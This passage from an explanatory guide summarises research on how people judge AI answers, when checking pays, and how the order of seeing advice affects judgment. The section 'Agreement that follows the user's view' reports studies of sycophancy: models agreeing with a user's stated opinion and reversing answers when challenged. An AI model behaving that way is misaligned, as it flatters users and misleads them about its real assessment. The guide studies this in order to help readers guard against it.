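The models had information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers responded sensibly to wording such as "I am not sure", which lowered their confidence. But longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with one sentence giving only the answer and how sure the model was.

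To test the effect of more accurate wording, the researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% if they had kept it. Warnings of doubt are therefore most useful to people who can look the answer up. All three models are now old, and newer ones may express their doubts better.

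### Asking more than once

Asking the same question in two separate conversations, already useful for estimating an AI's overall error rate, also gives a signal about a single answer. Unlike a stated probability, this signal does not depend on the AI's description of its own confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared the two signals and also combined them:

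score = ½ × share of answers that agree + ½ × average stated confidence in the agreed answer

Suppose an AI answers "B" twice, with confidence of 90% and 80%. The score for B is the average of the share of answers that are B (1) and their mean confidence (0.85), or about 0.93. If the second answer had been "C", the share would be 0.5 and the mean confidence 0.9, so the score for B would drop to 0.70.

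Del and colleagues tested three mid-sized open models on 17 subjects. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Subject | Stated confidence, one answer | Agreement, two answers | Both signals, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Law (part of humanities) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Asking twice and using both signals worked better than asking eight times and using either one alone, so it is well worth asking a second time but mostly not worth continuing to eight. In law, even combining both signals over eight answers reached only 0.68. Larger models may behave differently.

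### Cited sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people's final answers were right:

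| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of the second benefit.

Wrong answers had links too, so the presence of links was not a sign that an answer was right. The content of the links helped, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so clicking may not account for the whole difference. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users cannot assume elsewhere.

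Contradictions in an explanation were a useful warning that the answer was wrong. One explanation put Brazil's share of South Americans at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation was contradictory and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Most readers therefore missed or excused a contradiction they could have found with simple arithmetic. A consistent explanation is also little reassurance that an answer is right, because nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were consistent.

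### The dispute over explanations

Researchers disagree about whether an AI's explanations help people judge its answers or just make the answers more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Around 100 people per group judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either the AI or people working alone. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84% and the team 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve the team's accuracy, even though participants learned the right answer after each case. Explanations had looked most promising under that condition in the 2024 meta-analysis.

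The explanations did change which cases people got right. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of the AI's errors there were obvious to a human reader.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. Tracing the path can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because a path that runs through a wall doesn't rule out another way through. If an AI instead highlights the words that led it to call a review fake, the reader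 can see what influenced it but still can't tell whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by this test. All five in which the explanation allowed verification showed complementarity. Among the other 24 results, 21 showed none, and three showed it with the AI's answer and confidence but no explanation. The split may be this clean because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. Their account still explains more than the simpler view that explanations only persuade, because it predicts where explanations should work.

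*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. In one study, students solved visual pattern puzzles with an AI that was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. The 20 students who read a fluent explanation rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for the 20 who saw only probabilities. However, the differences among the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the revised paper reports them only as a description of the data. The comparison was also uneven because the two groups saw different mistakes, as the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities came from a small network built for such puzzles.

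In an earlier, smaller study with similar puzzles, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. The answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but made them more confident.

On law-school admission questions the ranking reversed. GPT-5 supplied the answers, again with four in ten wrong:

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall score |
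|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-5 alone scored 60% on these questions, so only the last group beat it. No group worked without AI, so the study cannot establish complementarity. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall score, so at least one is probably a copying error.

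The probabilities may have failed because GPT-5 often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. Its explanations may have worked because the researchers asked it for a sentence or two on every option, which gave readers something to compare with the question. That would fit Fok and Weld's theory, since a reader can check a verbal argument against a verbal question more easily than a verbal description against a picture. But the AI, the task and the style of explanation all differed between the two studies, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim to know which mattered.

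#### Explanations for radiologists

The evidence for explanations is somewhat stronger in medical experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those whose AI explained its output scored 83.8% on a measure that weights diseased and healthy scans equally, compared with 79.1% for those whose AI did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms.

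In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

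| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice when the AI is wrong. That may be true compared with the list, but doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as doctors who saw only a diagnosis. The main difference was that doctors who saw the reasoning accepted more correct diagnoses (91% to 94%, compared with 81% to 90%).

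The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also had a more accurate AI, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its diagnoses. This format kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, it had no significant advantage, though this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists.

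The figures for the list are the most useful warning here. Doctors usually work with lists of possible diagnoses, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop considering anything else.

### Agreement that follows the user's view

Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. So when a user mentions an opinion and the model agrees, the agreement often isn't independent support, though the user may count it as such.

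*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions with two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. It put each question both ways round to cancel out a model's own preference. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

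Small changes in wording also affected how often models agreed. They agreed 48% of the time when asked "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% of the time with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% of the time when the sentence ended in "maybe?". Many newer models are less likely to agree when the user adds "right?", but they still tend to agree with a user who sounds unsure. Some of the extra agreement with "maybe?" may be reasonable, since a model can truthfully agree that either name might be better.

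*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that turning a statement into a question removes most of the sycophancy in an AI's response. The researchers wrote 40 debatable questions and reworded each as a statement, a belief and a conviction. Responses to the questions showed almost no sycophancy. Responses to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher on the researchers' scale, and the scores rose with the certainty the user expressed. AI graders gave these scores, and part of the gap may come from the test's design, because a plain question contains no opinion to agree with.

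That objection applies less to the remedy they tested. Sycophancy fell more when a model first rewrote the user's statement as a question and then answered it than when the researchers told the model not to be sycophantic. It fell most when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model never saw the original statement.

Asking an AI a neutral question works much better than challenging its answer afterwards. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) tested models with the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Reasoning before answering made some models less likely to back down, but on subjective questions it tended to make them change their answers more. An AI that reverses itself under this pressure may be responding to the user's displeasure, so the reversal is weak evidence that its first answer was wrong.

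A user can avoid revealing a view by naming both options and asking for a comparison, such as "Compare renting and buying for someone in this position" rather than "I'm thinking of buying, does that make sense?" The user should include the details of the situation but leave out hopes, draft conclusions and phrases like "my plan". If the conversation already contains the user's opinion, starting a new one is safer. Some chatbots also carry memories between conversations, which the user may need to switch off. To check whether the AI is simply agreeing, the user can ask in one conversation whether renting is better than buying and in another whether buying is better than renting. If the AI says yes to both, its agreement is not evidence for either option.

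### How to read one answer

1. Ask a neutral question in a new conversation, without giving your own view. Request an answer, a probability, the main reason and a source for it.
2. Compare the probability with the AI's record on this type of task. If its wrong answers usually come with 95% as well, ignore the number. If they usually come with lower numbers than its right answers, treat a low number as a warning, even if it sounds high.
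3. Ask again in a separate conversation. If the answers conflict, look for other evidence. If they agree, be somewhat more confident, but less so in fields like law.
4. Skip over the fluency and length of the explanation and look for something you can check, such as a calculation, a quotation or a step you know from your own work. Look for statements that cannot both be true.
5. Open the source for the claim that the answer depends on, and make sure that it supports that claim.
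6. If the explanation contains nothing you can check, give the answer no extra credit for having one. Go back to the AI's track record, and decide whether the stakes justify the time that an independent check would take.

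## Deciding whether to accept, check or do it yourself

A user who has read an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or set it aside and do the work by hand. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on five numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the AI is wrong, which comes from its track record
- *d*, the chance that the check catches the error
- *L*, the loss from a wrong answer
- *c*, the cost of checking
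- *f*, the chance that the checker overturns a right answer

Checking pays if

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *L*

The left side is the loss the check prevents, assuming the checker corrects every error they catch. The right side is the effort of checking plus the loss when the checker changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose an AI prepares price quotations for a builder. It gets 2% of them wrong, and each wrong one costs $2,000. A $10 check that catches 60% of the errors saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $24 per quotation, so it is worthwhile if the checker never spoils a correct quotation. But if the checker spoils one correct quotation in 100, that adds 0.98 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $19.60 to the cost, and the builder spends $29.60 to save $24. The check breaks even if the checker spoils about 0.7% of correct quotations.

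### What changes with the stakes

Here are two other tasks, with *p* still at 2% and *d* at 60%:

| | Routine email | Price quotation | Deleting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong answer | $5 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of checking | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| Loss prevented | $0.06 | $24 | $2,400 |
| Net gain if *f* = 0 | −$0.94 | $14 | $2,300 |
| Net gain if *f* = 1% | −$0.99 | −$5.60 | $340 |

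Checking the email takes two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. Even a perfect check would save only ten cents, so anything longer than a glance is wasted. In the last column, an AI reports that it has copied a company's records and that the originals can be deleted. Nobody can undo the deletion if the AI is wrong, so the check is easily worth its cost.

*L* matters most when comparing tasks, because it can vary by a factor of thousands. Within one task, *f* deserves the most attention. For the quotations, one percentage point of *f* costs $19.60, while a point of *p* is worth $12 and a point of *d* only 40 cents. *f* has the largest effect because it applies to the 98% of answers that are right.

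Higher stakes don't make checking worthwhile if the checker is poor at telling wrong answers from right ones. When *L* is very large, *c* hardly matters and the condition simplifies to *d* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the checker has to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the checker has to be more than 199 times as likely.

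The formula makes one big simplification by assuming that both kinds of error cause the same loss. Someone who wrongly decides that the copy is incomplete only delays the deletion, at a cost of perhaps $100. Even if that happened with one good copy in five, it would add less than $20 to the cost of the check. In other cases, wrongly overruling the AI can do more harm than wrongly accepting its answer. If an AI warns of a gas leak, acting on a false alarm wastes an hour, but overruling a true one can kill people. In such cases the last term needs its own loss, *M*, in place of *L*.

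### How often checkers spoil right answers

People who plan a check usually think about *d* and forget *f*. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives figures for both, though for AI reviewers rather than people. One model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 786 right. Two other models, which had each scored the same on these questions when working alone, then reviewed its answers. One corrected 98 of the 214 errors (*d* = 46%) but spoiled 122 of the 786 right answers (*f* = 16%), leaving 762 right. The other corrected 93 errors (43%) and spoiled 66 right answers (8%), leaving 813 right. The first reviewer made the work worse, which no one could have known from its score when working alone or from how many errors it corrected. A record of checks should therefore include the right answers that the checker spoiled as well as the errors it caught.

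A check that works on easy questions may fail on hard ones. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), AI checkers rarely let wrong answers through unchanged on one set of science questions. But on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are harder to check, one of the same checkers passed wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was no reason to believe an answer.

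### When to do the work yourself

Doing the work by hand also has a price and an error rate. Suppose the builder's own staff need $40 of time per quotation and get 1% wrong, for an expected cost of $40 + 0.01 × $2,000 = $60. With *f* at 1%, the three options compare as follows:

| AI's error rate | Accept | Check | Do it yourself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 | $45.60 | $60 |
| 3% | $60 | $53.40 | $60 |
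| 10% | $200 | $108 | $60 |

Checking is the cheapest option only when the AI's error rate is between about 2.5% and 3.8%. The builder should accept the quotations unchecked below that range and have staff write them above it. If the checker never changes a right answer to a wrong one, the range widens to between 0.8% and 6.3%.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives similar thresholds for trusting, verifying or ignoring a result, but assumes that the check never fails. Verifying is then better than ignoring if the chance that the result is right is at least *c* divided by the value of a right result. It is better than trusting if the chance that the result is wrong is at least *c* divided by the damage a wrong result does. If a check costs $10, a right result is worth $100 and a wrong one does $2,000 of damage, verifying is best when the result is between 10% and 99.5% likely to be right.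 Real checks miss some errors and create others, so verifying is best over a much narrower range.

### How long to spend on a check

So far *c* and *d* have been fixed, but a longer check usually catches more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each extra minute adds less than the one before. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and causes ten hours of trouble if nobody finds it. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. The best check lasts about four minutes if the AI is wrong 2% of the time and about 12 minutes if it is wrong 10%.

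Either way, about 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. A more accurate AI lets the worker stop checking sooner, so the work gets faster but not better, until the AI is accurate enough that nobody should check it. Making checks easier, however, improves the finished work. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how search works, but the general point about easier checks seems sound.

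In this model, trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and a worker believes the rate is 1%, the worker spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who believes the AI is ten times worse than it is loses only seven minutes. Lijo concludes that it is better to err towards distrust. But the model doesn't include *f*, and this advice gets weaker the more often a checker spoils right answers.

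Checking can also use up most of the time that AI saves. According to Lijo, OpenAI announced that leading models could do a set of professional tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failed tasks, GPT-5's speed advantage fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if it is unlikely to repeat the mistake it is looking for. There are four main kinds:

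- **Another source.** If an AI reports that a contract ends on 30 June, read the contract.
- **A test that can fail.** Run a program on an input for which you already know the right output.
- **A recomputation.** Add up the invoices again from the originals, without using the AI's figures.
- **A person who has not seen the AI's answer.** Give a colleague only the question, then compare.

To look for a suspected error, a person needs a check that would fail if the error were there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI writing code. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of ones that would have exposed those defects.

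Rereading the answer is barely an independent check, since a mistake that looked plausible the first time usually still does. Asking the same model again has a similar weakness. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. The same model then reviewed the samples, either in the conversation where it had written them or in a new one. It scored 28.6% in the new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, on a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. The difference could be due to chance.

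Adding a review by a different model may catch more errors than having the original model review the work again. Two reviews by the original model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's best model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker model from a different developer did no better than the original. Different models also share mistakes. Song cites an analysis in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

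Bui and Mai found that two methods can agree and still be wrong. They compared two ways of producing answers for 48 reports on forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods gave the same answer for 43 of the reports, but when the researchers recomputed every answer from the data, each method was right on only eight. The two must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer at least 35 times.

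Whether a second check is worth paying for also depends on how independent it is of the first. In the builder's case, a first check that introduces no new errors leaves errors in 0.8% of all quotations. A second check that catches 60% of those errors saves $9.60, just under its $10 cost. It saves even less if the second checker tends to miss the same errors as the first.

Here are the common checks, roughly from cheapest to dearest:

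| Check | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the answer | Contradictions, gaps, obvious nonsense | Plausible errors |
| Ask the same model in a new conversation | Answers that change from one attempt to the next | Mistakes it makes every time |
| Ask a different model | Some of the first model's own mistakes | Mistakes that models share |
| Open the cited source | Invented references, misreadings | Errors in the source |
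| Recompute or run a test | Wrong arithmetic, broken code | A wrong question or assumption |
| Find a separate source | False facts, outdated information | Errors that both sources copied |
| Have a person start from scratch | Wrong assumptions, a misunderstood task | Mistakes that people and AI share |

The order varies with the task. A programmer may be able to run a test in seconds, but an expert's fresh opinion may cost more than the AI's answer is worth.

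### Overreliance as a choice about effort

Many researchers have attributed overreliance on AI to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that it is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

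Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted the path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On large mazes, which took much more work to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected an effect on medium mazes too, so this first test only partly supported the theory. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which are tedious to follow, led to more overreliance than highlighting did. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions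 when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

These results are good evidence that effort and reward affect checking, but mazes are unusually easy to check, and every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw. People may behave differently when checking takes an hour in a law library. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the idea to reviewing AI-written code and argues that verification must take less effort than uncritical acceptance. Taken literally, that is impossible, because accepting takes no effort at the time. Checking saves the reviewer trouble overall only if they would face some of the consequences of later errors.

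A rational person can also check too little. In the mathematical model in *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), an AI's advice can make people confident enough to stop looking for information that would have improved their decision. They save effort but make worse decisions than they would have without AI.

A later experiment found that whether people check an answer depends more on habit than on the answer itself. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked the web pages that 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Some always checked and others never did, and their earlier trust in chatbots explained this better than the properties of the answers. This doesn't refute the effort theory, because participants had little at stake, earning ten pence per question answered. People who consulted another AI tended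 to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. But the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers, so there was no particular reason for another AI to repeat them, whereas in ordinary use it might make the same mistakes.

### Confidence in AI and critical thinking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly for examples of how they used it. They reported thinking critically in 555 of 936 examples (59%). Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, went with about half the odds of critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability went with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the analysis included confidence in the AI for the specific task.

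Their reasons fit the calculation fairly well. Fifty-five people mentioned tasks too trivial to bother with, and 44 mentioned lack of time, including a salesperson who had a daily quota to meet and could not spend long thinking about the results. Another 58 people found it hard to inspect the AI's answers, for instance because they did not know the subject, so their *d* was low.

The survey can't establish that AI weakens critical thinking, though it is often cited as evidence of this. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation. Participants judged their own thinking from memory, and some confused using less effort with thinking less critically. The sample was young and used AI often. The survey also didn't measure whether the AI's answers were right, so some of the confident users may have been sensibly skipping checks on tasks the AI does well.

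### How often people check

People report checking AI output often. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave usable answers about how often they checked, three quarters said they did so at least sometimes, including 13% who always did, and 24% said rarely or never. In another survey, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), only 8.5% reported rarely verifying. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), high stakes prompted 38.9% of respondents to double-check.

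People seem to check less in records of real conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to classify 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When users replied to an answer they could have checked, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. This figure leaves out any checks they made elsewhere, so the true rate could be much higher. It also counts questions such as "Are you sure?", which are hardly independent checks. The answers made checking laborious, since 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority but only 1.33% contained a web address.

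Kelley and colleagues found that 11% of people checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Checking only then misses errors that look plausible, but selective checking can be very profitable if the warning signs predict errors well. Suppose 20 of the builder's 100 quotations come with low confidence and 8% of those are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the other 80. With *f* at 1%, checking all 100 loses $560, while checking only the 20 gains $1,352.

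## Whether to form your own view before seeing the AI's

Someone who reads the AI's answer first can no longer find out what they would have thought without it, so they have no independent answer to use in the four-way count. Their judgment may also change, because people look at a case differently once they have an answer in mind. Answering first avoids both problems, but it takes effort, and people can become attached to a wrong first answer.

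### How early advice steers judgment

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgments close to the first figure or opinion they see. Someone who reads "about $460,000" before valuing a house will probably value it closer to $460,000 than they otherwise would have. Early advice can also narrow the search for alternatives. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before examining a patient will look for signs of pneumonia and may never consider a blood clot.

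The order matters for everyday choices too. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people less if they had already read the reviews, and most when the summary was negative and came first.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These drops may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions could have raised the 80% and 82% figures.

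Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders directly in *Who Goes First?* Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, then saw the AI's and could revise.

The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or above. A finding at 58% is about as likely to be real as one at 61%, so if radiologists report the second much more often, the flag is probably influencing them. Radiologists who saw the AI's findings first reported 20% of those just below 60% and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's reported 25% and 40%, about half the jump.

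Nearly all of this influence was on non-urgent findings. When the AI flagged a life-threatening finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into life-threatening findings, though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

Moving towards an AI's answer can be reasonable. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then moved about 51% of the way towards it on average. The AI influenced them more under time pressure. The paper calls this shift moderate anchoring, but moving halfway is about right when the advice comes from an equal.

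### What answering first costs

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags changed their diagnosis in only 5% of the cases where the two disagreed. Their final diagnoses were 90% accurate and the AI was 94% accurate, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. Those who saw the AI's flags first were 91% accurate, but the study was too small to confirm a one-point difference. The radiologists who answered first also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

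The doctors in the kidney trial also answered first, and when they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they rejected its answer more than half the time. Someone who has already written down a wrong answer has to admit the mistake to take good advice.

The effect on time is less clear. Fogliato and colleagues expected answering first to slow the radiologists down, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

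*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites two studies in which time pressure may have made people more likely to stick with whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own decision. A third study suggested that when people are in a hurry, showing the AI's recommendation first gives a better balance of accuracy and speed.

### Five ways to order the work

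| Order | What happens | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | The person records an answer, sees the AI's and may revise | Leaves a record of unaided judgment | Attachment to the first answer |
| AI first | The person sees the AI's answer along with the case | Makes good advice easy to take | Anchoring |
| Both blind | The person and the AI answer separately, and someone compares the answers | Neither influences the other | Disagreements need a further step |
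| AI on request | The person sees the AI's answer only after asking for it | Keeps the AI out of easy cases | People may not ask when they most need help |
| AI as critic | The person submits an answer and the AI looks for faults in it | The person still has to think the case through | The AI may go along with the person |

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the blind method on ten existing datasets covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. If the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average.

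Having a second person judge blind did better because people resist advice that contradicts them. When the AI was right and the first person had initially given a different answer, that person switched only 34% of the time, while the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. The method did worse when the AI was wrong, because people who had started out right kept their answer 80% of the time, but the second person agreed with them only 47% of the time. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, the gains outweighed the losses.

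Applying these rates to the first example in the four-way count gives scores of about 83% for the blind method and about 79% for ordinary advice. The AI alone scored 85%, so even the blind method would not justify adding people.

The comparison also favours the blind method because it sets two people's work against one person's. The second person had to step in on 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues only simulated the procedure, by pairing answers that people had given separately. The method also needs people with some skill. On fake hotel reviews, where people alone scored 51%, it did worse than three of the seven versions of AI advice that included explanations.

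### Cognitive forcing

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves reconsider a diagnosis before settling on it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested and explained a swap for each meal, and was right 75% of the time.

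Some versions showed the suggestion at once. Three others used cognitive forcing. People had to answer first in one, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion in another, and click a button to see it in the third. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row follows from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
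| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people still did much worse than those without AI. Across all questions, it made no significant difference because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, forcing also makes people rely less on correct advice.

The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people pause and think, but not answering first in particular.

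#### When forcing pays

Whether forcing raises accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *G* the points gained when it is wrong and *H* the points lost when it is right. Forcing helps if

*p* · *G* > (1 − *p*) · *H*

In the meal experiment, *G* was 19 points and *H* about 5. With *p* at 25%, forcing gains 4.75 points and loses 3.75, for a net gain of one point. The break-even error rate is 5 / (19 + 5), or about 21%. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and *G* and *H* stayed the same, forcing would produce a net loss of about four points.

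The X-ray study supports the same conclusion. On the findings experts agree on most easily, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer were four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. Answering first therefore breaks even at an AI error rate of about 33%, far above the actual rate. Both estimates are rough, and neither accounts for some errors being more harmful than others. A hospital might accept lower average accuracy to catch a few dangerous mistakes.

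#### Who liked it and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues had mixed evidence for their finding that forcing was unpopular. People rated the forcing versions as more complex and, on average, liked and trusted them slightly less, but the differences in liking and trust could be due to chance. More clearly, people who liked and trusted the version they used did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the design its users say they prefer may therefore let more errors through.

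The researchers also measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys thinking hard, and concluded that forcing mostly helped people who scored high on it. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got the complete swap right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For low scorers, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be chance. But on the first half of the task, picking the ingredient to remove, the two groups gained about equally (21 and 17 points). Only the high scorers clearly disliked forcing.

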